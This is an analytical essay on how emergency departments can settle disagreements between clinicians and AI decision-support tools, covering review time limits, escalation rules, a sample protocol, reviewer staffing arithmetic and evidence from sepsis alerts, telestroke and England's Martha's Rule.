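Few treatments are completely reversible. SCCM tells clinicians to stop antibiotics if they find or strongly suspect another cause, but stopping can't undo an allergic reaction to the first dose. Staff should ideally take blood cultures before the first dose, because antibiotics can keep the cultures from detecting an infection. For sepsis with poor circulation, SCCM suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or about 2.1 liters for a 70-kilogram patient. An attending worried about the patient's heart could start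 with a small part of that and reassess before giving more.

The choice of stroke drug affects how late a reviewer can still change the plan. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend either alteplase or tenecteplase. Patients get 10% of the alteplase dose in the first minute and the rest over an hour, whereas tenecteplase is a single injection lasting 5 to 10 seconds. Ten minutes into an alteplase infusion, about three-quarters of the dose is still in the bag, so a reviewer who objects could still stop the rest. Starting alteplase is still not a safe interim action, because the first quarter can cause a bleed and may be too little to clear the clot. With either drug, staff should settle the disagreement before starting. Meanwhile, they can prepare the dose and put off inserting any catheter that might cause bleeding if the patient gets the drug.

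Holding a treatment also does less harm if the clinician didn't intend to give it. Suppose the reviewer is the original one, and each minute of delay does 0.5 points of harm to patients who need the drug and none to those who don't. If the attending wants to give the drug and the AI advises against it, 63 of every 100 patients need the drug but get it only after the review. The average harm is 0.315 points a minute, and the break-even wait is 3.5 minutes.

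If the attending wants to withhold the drug and the AI recommends it, no patient would receive it without a review. Waiting for the review harms only the 18 patients in 100 for whom the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, because the drug helps them less than it would have earlier. The average harm is 0.09 points a minute, and the break-even wait is 12 minutes. A department could therefore allow more time to review a decision to withhold the drug than a decision to give it.

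### When no action is neutral

The rule about reversible actions works badly when a drug is dangerous both to give and to withhold. Suppose an 80-year-old arrives with a severe stroke, and an MRI from two years ago showed 14 microbleeds. The attending wants to give thrombolysis, and the AI advises against it. Withholding the drug during the review means following the AI's advice for that time, while the blocked artery keeps damaging the brain. Giving the drug carries out the attending's plan, and a reviewer can't undo the dose.

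Schlemm and colleagues estimated that, for patients with more than ten microbleeds, the drug raises the odds of recovering well enough to live independently by 3% to 51%, depending on age, severity and delay, but also raises the odds of death by 16% to 38%. When they weighted each outcome for quality of life, they found that the drug would do more harm than good for an 80-year-old with a stroke scoring 15 on the standard 42-point severity scale, however early treatment began. For a 60-year-old with a score of 5, it would do more good than harm if given within 262 minutes of the stroke.

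These estimates support withholding the drug during a review for the 80-year-old and keeping any review very short for the 60-year-old. The support is weak because, in both cases, the uncertainty range for the combined result included the possibility of no effect. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the drug's usefulness uncertain for patients already known to have more than ten microbleeds.

If the two plans are this close on average, another doctor's general opinion is worth little, because L is small. A reviewer could do more by checking facts that would change the estimate, such as whether the old scan belongs to this patient and whether the stroke began when the family thinks it did. She could also check whether a large artery is blocked, because a specialist may then be able to remove the clot mechanically. Schlemm and colleagues' results don't apply to patients who have that procedure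 as well as the drug.

The patient's own priorities could settle the matter, since only some people would accept a higher risk of death for a better chance of living independently. Prabhakaran and colleagues want clinicians to discuss the risks with the patient or a representative when feasible. If the patient can't consent and no representative is immediately available, they consider it justified to treat an otherwise eligible patient. But the attending and the AI disagree about whether this patient, who has 14 known microbleeds, is eligible. The department has to decide beforehand which plan takes effect if they still disagree when time runs out.

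## What a written protocol has to specify

If staff wait until a disagreement arises to work out who decides, that discussion also takes time. Suppose it takes three minutes and each minute of waiting does 0.5 points of harm, as in the faster of the earlier examples. The delay then does 1.5 points of harm, more than the 1.1 points the review was expected to gain. Even if staff chose a slightly better decision holder than a fixed rule would have, the patient would probably be worse off.

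Rank and fear of blame also affect choices made on the spot. In the trauma experiment, a surgical resident worried that they would be afraid to go against an AI, and a nurse may find it even harder to contradict a senior colleague who cites an AI. Nurses, residents and attendings can discuss a rule on more equal terms before there is a patient, because nobody yet knows whether it will favor them. Someone who later speaks up can point to the rule, which makes the objection less personal.

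The main argument against deciding beforehand is that nobody can foresee every patient. A rule that suits most people with sepsis may be dangerous for someone whose kidneys have failed, and staff may follow it even after one of them has noticed the problem. This nearly happened at a hospital in Nevada, according to a nurse who worked there.

### A sepsis alert in Henderson

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

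When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid properly, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The article gives neither the woman's diagnosis nor what happened to her later. She may well have had sepsis, and a dialysis patient in septic shock can still need some fluid, so it isn't certain that the order would have harmed her. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1374* (2026), is worded with similar caution. It uses the article's publication date, February 17, 2026, because nobody has given a date for the event.

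The alert only predicted that the woman had sepsis. The hospital's protocol turned that prediction into an order for fluids, so the alert and Hart could both have been right.

Departments usually settle arguments between colleagues by rank, and the charge nurse outranked Hart. But she cited the alert as her reason, whereas Hart had examined the patient. Letting clinicians override the AI would not have settled the disagreement, because the more senior clinician agreed with the AI. The hospital told Scientific American that it sees AI as supporting its care teams' judgment, but that does not establish whose judgment counts when team members disagree.

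In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist for Stanford Health Care, says that if a doctor and a nurse disagree, "believe the nurse". He was talking about whom to consult when developing AI tools, and as a bedside rule it would not have helped in Henderson, where both people arguing were nurses. A protocol has to rank the people involved against each other as well as against the AI, and it can't do this by seniority alone.

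The Henderson case also supports the objection to written rules, since the order for fluids came from one. But that rule dictated the treatment, whereas a rule about who decides would have left the decision to a physician who knew about the catheter. A rule of this kind would still need a backup, because it could fail if, for example, that physician was in the middle of a resuscitation.

### Who may stop an order

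Hospitals already have a chain of command for staff who think a colleague is making a dangerous mistake. A nurse who can't resolve a concern takes it to the next person up, typically the charge nurse, then a nursing supervisor, then a senior doctor. In Henderson, the charge nurse had given the order. A nurse therefore needs permission to skip anyone already involved in the disagreement and go straight to a physician.

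The two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from aviation, is quicker. A team member who sees a safety problem raises it, and raises it again if the first response is missing or inadequate. If that also fails, they take stronger action, such as stopping the procedure or calling a supervisor. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork program developed by US government agencies, teaches the rule to hospital staff. In aviation, a pilot whose colleague fails to respond to two challenges may take over the controls.

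A nurse usually can't take over in the same way. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he couldn't prescribe dopamine, so after he refused, the woman's very low blood pressure went untreated until a physician happened to overhear. A right to stop an order is safe only if someone authorized to choose another treatment is required to respond quickly.

Stopping a correct order also delays treatment. Suppose each minute of delay does 0.5 points of harm and carrying out a wrong order does 10. If the physician takes three minutes to respond and can always tell right orders from wrong ones, stops do more good than harm as long as more than 13% of the stopped orders were wrong. If the physician takes ten minutes, the threshold rises to 33%. When a physician can respond quickly, a nurse's objections can therefore be worth acting on even if most of them are mistaken.

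The disputed order should wait until the decision holder has heard the reason for the objection and made a choice, or until the time limit runs out. A reply alone should not end the stop. On the Tupolev, the instructor answered the copilot's objection, and the crew kept descending.

### An escalation rule built into the software

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose software that escalates some conflicts itself. Their rule covers cases where the AI's output conflicts with a mandatory hospital protocol, and it works as follows:

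1. The software checks whether a mandatory protocol applies to the patient and whether the AI's output differs from it. If the two match, the rule does nothing.
2. If they differ, the software compares a measure of risk with a threshold that the hospital or unit has set.
3. If the risk is above the threshold, the software stops automated decision-making and sends the conflict to a clinical supervisor. Only a clinician can authorize a departure from the protocol.
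4. Otherwise, the software suppresses the AI's output, and the protocol stands.

The explanation and the formula don't quite match. The explanation says the software escalates when following the protocol might endanger the patient, but the formula tests the risk of the AI's output. If that means the risk of following the AI's recommendation, the software would suppress a safe recommendation that contradicted a dangerous protocol, even though a supervisor should see it.

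Suppressing minor conflicts spares staff some interruptions, but they never learn that the AI disagreed. If the threshold is too high, some of the hidden conflicts will be dangerous. A department using this rule would need to log suppressed outputs and check a sample of them.

Zikos and colleagues suggest that the software should respond in under two seconds during emergency triage, but they set no time limit for the supervisor and don't say what happens if nobody answers. They describe their framework as conceptual and illustrate it with a single hypothetical patient.

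The rule would have made no difference in Henderson, because the alert and the hospital's protocol agreed. Under another of their rules, the software requests missing information when the AI is too uncertain and the software can identify what is missing. If it had requested the woman's dialysis status before anyone ordered fluids, there might have been no argument.

### Choosing the trigger and the decision holder

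The trigger determines how often staff have to interrupt their work. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review, found four studies that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. At those rates, a hypothetical department with 60 alerts a day would have between 7 and 23 overrides a day, too many to make a phone call about each one.

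Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Bedside staff have to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. A protocol with a broad trigger could also pull staff away from these patients.

Having someone else check the alerts first can reduce the load. The Colorado Sun reports that the UCHealth hospital system began sending sepsis alerts to a remote center instead of to bedside staff. Intensive care nurses at the center can read the patient's chart and look into the room through a camera. They could dismiss an alert triggered by an old result, but they might not notice a catheter under a hospital gown.

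In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz suggests that conflicts in emergency care could go automatically to human review, particularly when the AI indicates low confidence or high risk. High risk is a sensible trigger, since a review is worth more when a mistake would do more harm. Low confidence is less reliable, because an AI can report high confidence when the record lacks something important. The department would also have to say who conducts the review, since the attending who disagrees with the AI is already, in a sense, a human reviewer.

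Many researchers share the professional bodies' view that clinicians should make the final decision. Ten of the 18 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* emphasized this view.

The American College of Emergency Physicians takes a similar position. Its AI task force published three reports in 2025, which are described in UW–Madison's *UW physician helps shape national guidance on AI in emergency medicine*. The reports' priorities include keeping physicians involved in clinical decisions, and one report recommends clear institutional policies on generative AI. The task force has since become a permanent committee that guides the college's policy.

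Almost any protocol can keep a physician involved, but a department still has to name one physician for every patient, including those who have only just arrived, like the woman in Henderson.

### Recording the decision, or skipping the record

A protocol can base the time limit for a review on the break-even wait for each treatment. The limit should run from the moment someone objects, and paperwork can also use up some of that time.

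*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Mattay and colleagues of software that advises on scan orders and provides a structured way to document overrides. Clinicians took an average of 24 seconds to deal with an alert about a questionable order. They changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders because of an alert, though this figure may be so low partly because many orders triggered no alert. Still, it gives little reason to expect that documenting an override will make clinicians reconsider it.

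A delay of 24 seconds hardly matters for most scans, but it is nearly twice the break-even wait of 13 seconds in the cardiac arrest example. The same review mentions an "emergency medical exception" that lets clinicians bypass the software's recommendations. The review's text credits this feature to an article by Fishe, but a table lists it under Mattay and colleagues' study, which seems more likely. A protocol needs a similar exception, with staff completing the record afterward.

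Berz wants hospitals to record the AI's output and how clinicians weighed it against the clinical facts. The record should also include times, because without them a department can't tell whether a review delayed treatment.

Berz also proposes telling patients about differing recommendations and creating standing panels with members from medicine, data science, law and ethics. A panel can't meet during an emergency, but it could review the protocol regularly and settle recurring arguments about alert thresholds, which nobody at the bedside can change.

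The table compares these designs with the rules hospitals already use for disputes among staff.

| | CURE-AI escalation rule | Automatic human review | Override record for scans | Two-challenge rule with chain of command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | AI's output conflicts with a hospital protocol and risk is high | Conflict with the AI, particularly at low confidence or high risk | Clinician overrides advice about a scan | Colleague's safety concern remains unresolved |
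| Decision holder | Clinician, after escalation to a supervisor | Not specified | Ordering clinician | Next person up who has authority |
| Interim action | Automated decisions stop | Not specified | None needed | Colleague may stop the action |
| Time limit | None for the supervisor | Not specified | None needed | Two challenges, but no set time |
| If nobody answers | Not specified | Not specified | Does not apply | Go to the next person up |
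| Record | Not specified | AI's output and how clinicians weighed it | Structured reason | Depends on the hospital |

### A sample protocol

The following protocol is an untested illustration. A department would have to supply its own contact list and set a time limit and a default action for each dangerous treatment.

1. Trigger: Use this protocol when an AI's output and a clinician's plan call for different actions, or when staff disagree about acting on an AI's output, and a wrong choice could kill or permanently harm the patient. Anyone on the team can start it by saying "Stop, I need the attending" and giving a reason. The absence of an alert does not count as output.
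2. Decision holder: The patient's attending decides. If the patient has no attending yet, the attending in charge of the shift decides. Nobody of lower rank may restart a stopped order.
3. Interim action: Continue everything that nobody disputes. Hold the disputed step and check that the AI used the right patient's current results. In a cardiac arrest, or if the airway is closing, skip the hold and the review. The team leader decides immediately.
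4. Reviewer: If the attending still disagrees with the AI, she calls the reviewer listed for that treatment and describes the patient before mentioning the AI's output. If the reviewer confirms an important fact that the output doesn't take into account, the attending's plan stands. Otherwise, the reviewer chooses. The attending can skip the call if a second clinician at the bedside has confirmed such a fact.
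5. Time limit: The attending responds within two minutes of the stop. The review ends at the limit listed for the treatment, also counted from the stop.
6. No answer: If the attending doesn't respond within two minutes, call the backup physician, who takes over as decision holder. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the decision holder decides alone. A trainee who can't reach either physician follows the default for that treatment.
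7. Record: Once the patient is safe, write down the AI's output, the competing plans, who decided, the times and a one-line reason. Do this whether or not the decision followed the AI. Managers may not punish anyone for stopping an order in good faith.

Item 4 is the most debatable because it can take the final decision away from the doctor at the bedside. It follows the approach that worked best in the hypothetical department from the earlier sections. A department that trusts its attendings more than its software could let the reviewer advise and leave the choice to the attending.

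### The sample protocol in Henderson

Under this protocol, Hart stops the fluids and says that the woman is on dialysis. The charge nurse can't restart the order. Nobody disputes moving the woman to a room or taking her vital signs, so that work continues. The woman has no attending yet, so Hart and the charge nurse call the attending in charge of the shift. That attending must respond within two minutes, so Hart no longer depends on a physician overhearing the argument.

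The attending chooses dopamine instead of the fluids that the hospital's response to the alert calls for. That would normally require her to phone a reviewer, but she can skip the call because she and Hart have both seen the catheter. Even if the software already had the patient's kidney disease in its data, the catheter would still count as a fact the alert didn't take into account, because the alert estimated the patient's risk of sepsis, not how much fluid she could tolerate.

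If Hart had been wrong and the woman had needed the fluids immediately, she would have lost 1 point during the two-minute delay, at the earlier rate. She would have lost more if the attending had taken longer to decide, so the department should measure how long stops last in practice.

### A sick patient and no alert

Suppose a nurse thinks a patient looks seriously ill, but the sepsis software has not raised an alert. A colleague says the patient can wait, since the software would have raised one if anything were wrong.

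A missing alert can have several causes. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes an emergency department tool that monitors more than 150 variables and alerts nurses to a high risk of sepsis, unless another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. Such a tool might send no alert for the woman on the kitchen floor because a seizure better explains the pattern, although she could still have an infection. She could also have a dangerous condition that the tool isn't designed to detect.

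The more cases the software misses, the less reassuring the absence of an alert should be. Suppose 20% of similar patients have sepsis, and the software raises an alert for 20% of those who don't. If it detects 80% of sepsis cases, a patient without an alert has about a 6% chance of having sepsis. If it detects only a third, the chance is about 17%, slightly below the original 20%. Berz cites research in which hospital AI models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Those models had a different task, but a department shouldn't assume its own software misses few patients.

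Nurses may also notice deterioration before a device does. Scientific American reports that UC Davis Health tried a chest-worn sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said nurses were much faster at catching patients who were really sick. The hospital said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

Under the sample protocol, a missing alert doesn't count as output, so the nurse isn't disagreeing with an AI and no reviewer is needed. She tells the attending what she has seen, and her colleague can't use the missing alert as a reason to wait. If the attending dismisses her concern, she can repeat it and then take it up the chain of command. If the software had given the patient a low triage score, the nurse could use the protocol to challenge it.

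### A resident alone at night

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) describes a hypothetical 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that changes with her position and gets worse when someone presses on her chest. Her ECG is normal and she has no worrying risk factors, so a medical student suggests sending her home to see a cardiologist later. The AI software rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admitting her for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle.

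Suppose the doctor is instead a resident working alone at 3 a.m., with the attending at home. The protocol applies because sending home a patient having a heart attack could kill her. The interim action is easy, since she can stay in the department while the resident repeats the ECG and troponin test. The attending has two minutes to answer the phone, but the decision to discharge her can wait for the results.

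Heslin proposes structuring the phone call with SEED, which stands for "Surface, Explore, Evaluate, Decide". The resident first explains what she would do and how the software's recommendation differs. She and the attending then discuss which facts each conclusion relies on, what the software might be missing and what would happen if either plan were wrong. Finally, they decide what to do, how to justify it and what follow-up the patient needs. Heslin designed SEED for teaching and has not yet tested it, but the questions would also help an attending who can't see the patient.

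The resident probably needs this help more than an attending. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in 12 emergency departments where less experienced clinicians had more difficulty interpreting the output of a cardiac decision support tool. The paper also recommends monitoring override rates by clinicians' seniority. If residents at one hospital almost never override the software while attendings often do, the residents may be deferring to it too readily.

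Software could also adjust to the user's experience, but this can backfire. Zikos and colleagues propose multiplying the AI's uncertainty by the risk of the decision and deferring to a human when the result is above a limit, which they suggest could be higher for an attending than for a resident. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.2 and the risk is 3, so the result is 0.6. If the limits are 0.8 for an attending and 0.5 for a resident, the software would proceed automatically for the attending but leave the decision to the resident. The less experienced doctor would make more of the difficult decisions, unless the software passed them to someone senior.

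If neither the attending nor the backup physician answers, the resident follows the default for chest pain, which is to keep the patient and repeat the tests. This occupies a bed for a few hours. A default is much harder to write for a dispute about a clot-dissolving drug, because neither giving nor withholding the drug is safe. A resident who can't reach a senior doctor would have to follow an instruction written by someone who never saw the patient.

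## Keeping a reviewer within reach

To spare the resident that default, the department has to make sure a senior doctor answers the phone. The sample protocol says to call "the reviewer listed for that treatment", but the listed reviewer may not give an opinion in time.

Suppose an attending disagrees with stroke software at 3 a.m., and the on-call list gives only "neurology" as the contact. The operator pages a doctor who swapped out of the shift that afternoon. When the right neurologist calls back, she is at home and can't open the scan, so the attending describes it to her. She thinks the clot-dissolving drug would be a mistake, but she doesn't know whether she is allowed to stop it.

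The list has to name a reviewer for every hour, and each reviewer has to know which hours are theirs. One phone number that always rings the current reviewer is safer than a page of personal numbers.

The next requirement is a channel that somebody answers. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, list calls, texts, secure chat and email among the ways radiologists and emergency physicians communicate, and note that they typically reserve speech for life-threatening findings because it interrupts other work. A dispute about a treatment that could kill the patient justifies the interruption, since a text marked "delivered" may still be unread.

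The reviewer also needs the patient's record, the images and the AI's output on her screen. A four-minute login alone would exceed the 2.2-minute break-even wait in the faster of the earlier examples. The department should test each reviewer's access before her first shift.

The reviewer must be competent in the matter under dispute and have the hospital's authority to change the plan. The bedside nurse must know the reviewer has that authority, or the nurse may wait for the attending to confirm the change.

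Finally, the reviewer needs a backup. If each of them misses one call in ten, only one call in 100 goes unanswered, provided that the backup is no more likely to miss a call when the reviewer has missed it. Two emergency physicians in the same department may both be at the same cardiac arrest, so the backup should come from another team or another building.

### Who could do it

A second emergency physician can examine the patient in person, which a reviewer on the phone cannot do. But she has her own patients, and a small department may have no second physician at night.

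An on-call specialist knows the disputed treatment best but may be operating during the day and asleep at night. Aydin and colleagues recommend that radiologists on night shifts limit naps to 20 minutes, because longer ones can lead to deep sleep and grogginess on waking. A specialist woken at home by a call has probably slept longer than that. A remote physician on a night shift is already awake, but Aydin and colleagues warn that fatigue can make night readings less accurate.

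A pharmacist may settle many disputes about doses, drug interactions and failing kidneys faster than a doctor can, but can't judge whether a streak on a CT scan is a bleed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized project in which an emergency department's sepsis warnings went to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians.

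The table is a rough comparison, and local arrangements will differ.

| | Day | Night | Rural hospital with one physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second emergency physician | In the building, but busy | In larger departments | None |
| On-call specialist | May be operating or in clinic | Usually at home | Often none for the treatment in dispute |
| Remote physician | Yes, if the hospital pays for cover | Yes, if she is working a shift | Probably the only second doctor |
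| Pharmacist | Yes, for disputes about drugs | Sometimes, often by phone | Sometimes, often by phone |

A large department could have its second emergency physician review most disputes and a specialist review those about clot-dissolving drugs. The rural hospital has little choice but to use a remote physician. Its only doctor can't spend several minutes on the phone while the patient gets worse, so a nurse should make the call and have the record open before the doctor has to speak.

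### Remote advice for stroke

Many hospitals already call a remote reviewer for stroke. In telestroke, a specialist at another site looks at the scan, often sees the patient by video and advises on thrombolysis.

*Telestroke and Timely Treatment and Outcomes in Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* compares 3,036 patients who might have qualified for the drug. Patients assessed by a remote specialist had higher odds of getting it, but they waited longer after arrival and were less likely to get it within 60 minutes. If they needed a transfer, they also spent longer at the first hospital. The consultation may have caused the delay, or hospitals without their own stroke specialist may be slower for other reasons. A cohort study can't easily separate the two explanations.

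Older evidence looks better: *The Advantageous Impact of Telestroke* summarizes a 2020 meta-analysis of 19 studies by Lazarus and colleagues, in which telestroke shortened the average time from first symptoms to treatment by 28 minutes and lowered the odds of dying in the hospital by a third. The older and newer results could both be true. A patient who gets the drug at a local hospital may be treated sooner after the first symptoms than one who travels an hour to a specialist, even if the local hospital is slower once the patient arrives. For a protocol, the time after arrival matters more, because that is when the AI and the attending disagree.

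Remote advice can also save time inside the hospital if it replaces a slower way of contacting people. *The Role of Videoconferencing Teleconsultation in Improving Transfer Efficiency and Functional Outcomes* compares 41 rural stroke patients who had a video consultation with 42 who went through the standard referral process. All needed a transfer. Patients with a video consultation left the first hospital after an average of 95 minutes, compared with 132 minutes for the others. Nearly all of the difference arose between the scan of the patient's blood vessels and the notification, a step that took 45 minutes with video and 80 without. The study was small and retrospective, but the result suggests that the consultation saved time on communication.

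Who is with the patient also matters. *Telestroke management during the Hajj seasons 2023–2024* cites a study by Loggini and colleagues in which patients got the drug faster when a specialist saw them in person than when one advised remotely. When a midlevel provider, such as a nurse practitioner, helped with the remote consultation, the remote patients got it faster. But the faster treatment did not improve short-term outcomes. During the Hajj, a virtual hospital in Saudi Arabia supported stroke care amid huge crowds. The median time to treatment was 77.5 minutes in 2023 and 85 minutes in 2024, well over the 60-minute goal.

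A remote emergency physician would often have a harder job than a remote stroke specialist. Much of the thrombolysis decision depends on a scan that both doctors can see. A dispute about the woman from the kitchen floor might depend on whether her abdomen is tender, and the remote doctor would have to ask someone else to check.

### The staffing arithmetic

The number of reviewers a department needs depends on how often people call them. For illustration, if 150 patients a day receive AI advice and 8% of these cases produce a disagreement that needs a review, there are 12 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would occupy a dedicated reviewer for two hours in every 24.

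Few hospitals would pay for that, so suppose ten of them share one reviewer. If she gets five calls an hour and can handle six, the average caller waits 50 minutes before she picks up. Calls arrive in clusters, and a reviewer with so little spare time takes hours to catch up after each cluster. If *a* is the number of calls per hour and *s* is the number she can finish per hour, the average wait is *a*/(*s*(*s* − *a*)) hours, which here is 5/(6 × 1).

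The table adds more reviewers and also shows what happens if calls double for several hours.

| Arrangement | Callers who have to wait | Average queue | Average queue when calls double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer in each of ten hospitals | 8% | 55 seconds | 2 minutes |
| One shared reviewer | 83% | 50 minutes | Keeps growing |
| Two shared reviewers | 25% | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
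| Three shared reviewers | 6% | 16 seconds | 2 minutes |

Three shared reviewers answer faster on average than ten separate ones, because a caller waits only if all three are busy. They are also much cheaper, because covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting leave. Three posts need about 13 people and ten need 42. Even with three posts, the reviewers spend only 28% of their time on reviews. The hospitals pay for the idle time because it lets somebody answer at once. Reviewers can fill it with other work only if they can drop that work immediately.

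These figures assume that calls arrive at random and independently, at the same average rate day and night. They also assume that most reviews are shorter than ten minutes and a few are much longer, and that reviewers take calls in the order they arrive. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the wait for a single shared reviewer would fall from 50 minutes to 25.

The least safe assumption is that disagreements at different hospitals arise independently. Suppose a software supplier sends all ten hospitals an update that makes its alerts fire more readily. Disagreements would rise at every hospital on the same morning, when the hospitals were relying on each other's spare capacity. With one shared reviewer and twice the usual calls, the queue would grow by four calls an hour. After three hours, at least 12 people would be waiting, and the newest would wait about two hours.

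Taking urgent calls first helps less than one might expect. Suppose a fifth of the calls are urgent, and the single reviewer always takes those next but finishes any review she has already started. Urgent callers would still wait ten minutes on average, and the others an hour.

The break-even wait includes the review itself as well as the time in the queue. In the slower of the earlier examples, the limit was 22 minutes. With two shared reviewers, the queue and the review together take about 12 minutes on an ordinary day but about 33 minutes during the surge, when the average review would do more harm than good. With three reviewers, the total stays near 12 minutes even in the surge. In the faster example, the limit was 2.2 minutes, so a ten-minute review would not be worthwhile with any number of reviewers. The department would have to shorten the review to one question or leave the decision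 to the attending.

### England's Martha's Rule

England has a national service for urgent reviews, though AI has no formal role in it. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can request a rapid review if they think nobody is responding to a patient's deterioration. The rule's name comes from Martha Mills, a 13-year-old hospital patient who developed sepsis and died in 2021. Her family had warned staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner found she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

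NHS England's *Implementation of Martha's Rule* describes round-the-clock access to a critical care outreach team, a group with intensive care skills that goes to patients elsewhere in the hospital. Many other countries call a similar group a rapid-response team. The core standards in NHS England's *Martha's Rule* require a reviewer who isn't directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. The reviewer must be able to assess deterioration, and must either do the review or quickly find the right clinician. An AI protocol could also let the reviewer call in another clinician, since no reviewer knows every treatment, but each handover uses some of the time available for review. The standards say that staff should trigger reviews promptly but set no limit in minutes, so a hospital could meet them and still respond too slowly for a stroke.

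According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Families and carers made 72% of them. Reviewers judged that 4,336 calls concerned acute deterioration, with these results:

| Main outcome of calls about acute deterioration | Calls | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only, with no change to care | 1,832 | 42% |
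| Transfer to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care | 574 | 13% |
| Another change in treatment | 1,930 | 45% |

Staff made only 1,937 of the calls, but 60% of those concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. A colleague's concern therefore looks like a fairly good trigger, although families may often call about other real problems, such as a delayed test or a medication error.

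The figures most relevant to AI are about early warning scores, which combine measurements such as pulse and temperature to indicate when staff should escalate. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of them (81%), the score would not have triggered an escalation, yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. This supports the sample protocol's rule that staff should not treat the absence of an alert as a reason to wait.

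The figures cover only patients about whom somebody called, so they can't show how often the scores miss deterioration overall. They also can't show whether the changes in treatment helped, and NHS England urges caution about using them to compare escalation tools. The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* from NIHR, England's public funder of health research, is under way and treats the effect on deterioration as an open question.

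NHS England has set a deadline of March 2028 for bringing Martha's Rule to all emergency departments (*NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es*, 2026). A pilot ran from September 2025 to March 2026 in seven trusts, the organizations that run English hospitals. It produced 69 calls, or roughly one every three weeks in each trust. NHS England says that the pilot worked without extra clinical staff and that some calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care.

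A team can handle one call every three weeks. The hypothetical hospital in the staffing example has 12 reviews a day, about 250 times as many, so the pilot is no evidence that existing staff could manage them. Even on the wards, where use is growing and reached a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, a typical hospital gets only a handful of calls a month. A department that wants to use its existing outreach team as the reviewer needs a trigger nearly as selective as Martha's Rule.

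### How many reviews a sepsis tool could cause

Alerts come much more often than that. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, and Epic says 731 hospitals use it. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

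At MetroHealth, a large hospital in Cleveland, the published figures imply that this threshold would flag about 14 patients a day, about three of whom had sepsis. If clinicians wanted to withhold antibiotics from the other 11, this one tool would use nearly all of the day's 12 reviews. The count includes inpatients, but an emergency department may get more than its share of the alerts. Alerts were most common soon after arrival, both at Wong and colleagues' sites and at the Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

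The number is much higher if each alert counts separately, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. At ten minutes per review, that would take a reviewer about three and a half to six hours. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues report six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately. They tested a version not adjusted to local patients, so an adjusted version might do better.

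A protocol should therefore allow one review for each dispute, however many times the alert repeats. It could also silence the alert for a few hours after the review. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the same eight-hour silence made the model worse at telling higher-risk moments from lower-risk ones. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They attribute this to patients who later develop sepsis often setting off a false alert early on, which then hides the alerts closer to the time they become ill. If the department silences repeats, it should schedule another assessment of the patient and let any new abnormal finding reopen the dispute.

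Too many calls also wear people out. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a report that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model. A reviewer who has taken many pointless calls may pay less attention to the next one, even if the attending is wrong that time.

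A reviewer who stays alert could still do harm if the trigger for review is too broad. In the earlier break-even example, the reviewer did net harm whenever the first plan was wrong less than about one time in seven. An attending who withheld antibiotics from every patient the sepsis tool flagged would be wrong 13% to 26% of the time. In practice, she will mostly withhold them from the patients who look least likely to have sepsis, and at some hospitals she might be wrong in fewer than one in seven of those cases.

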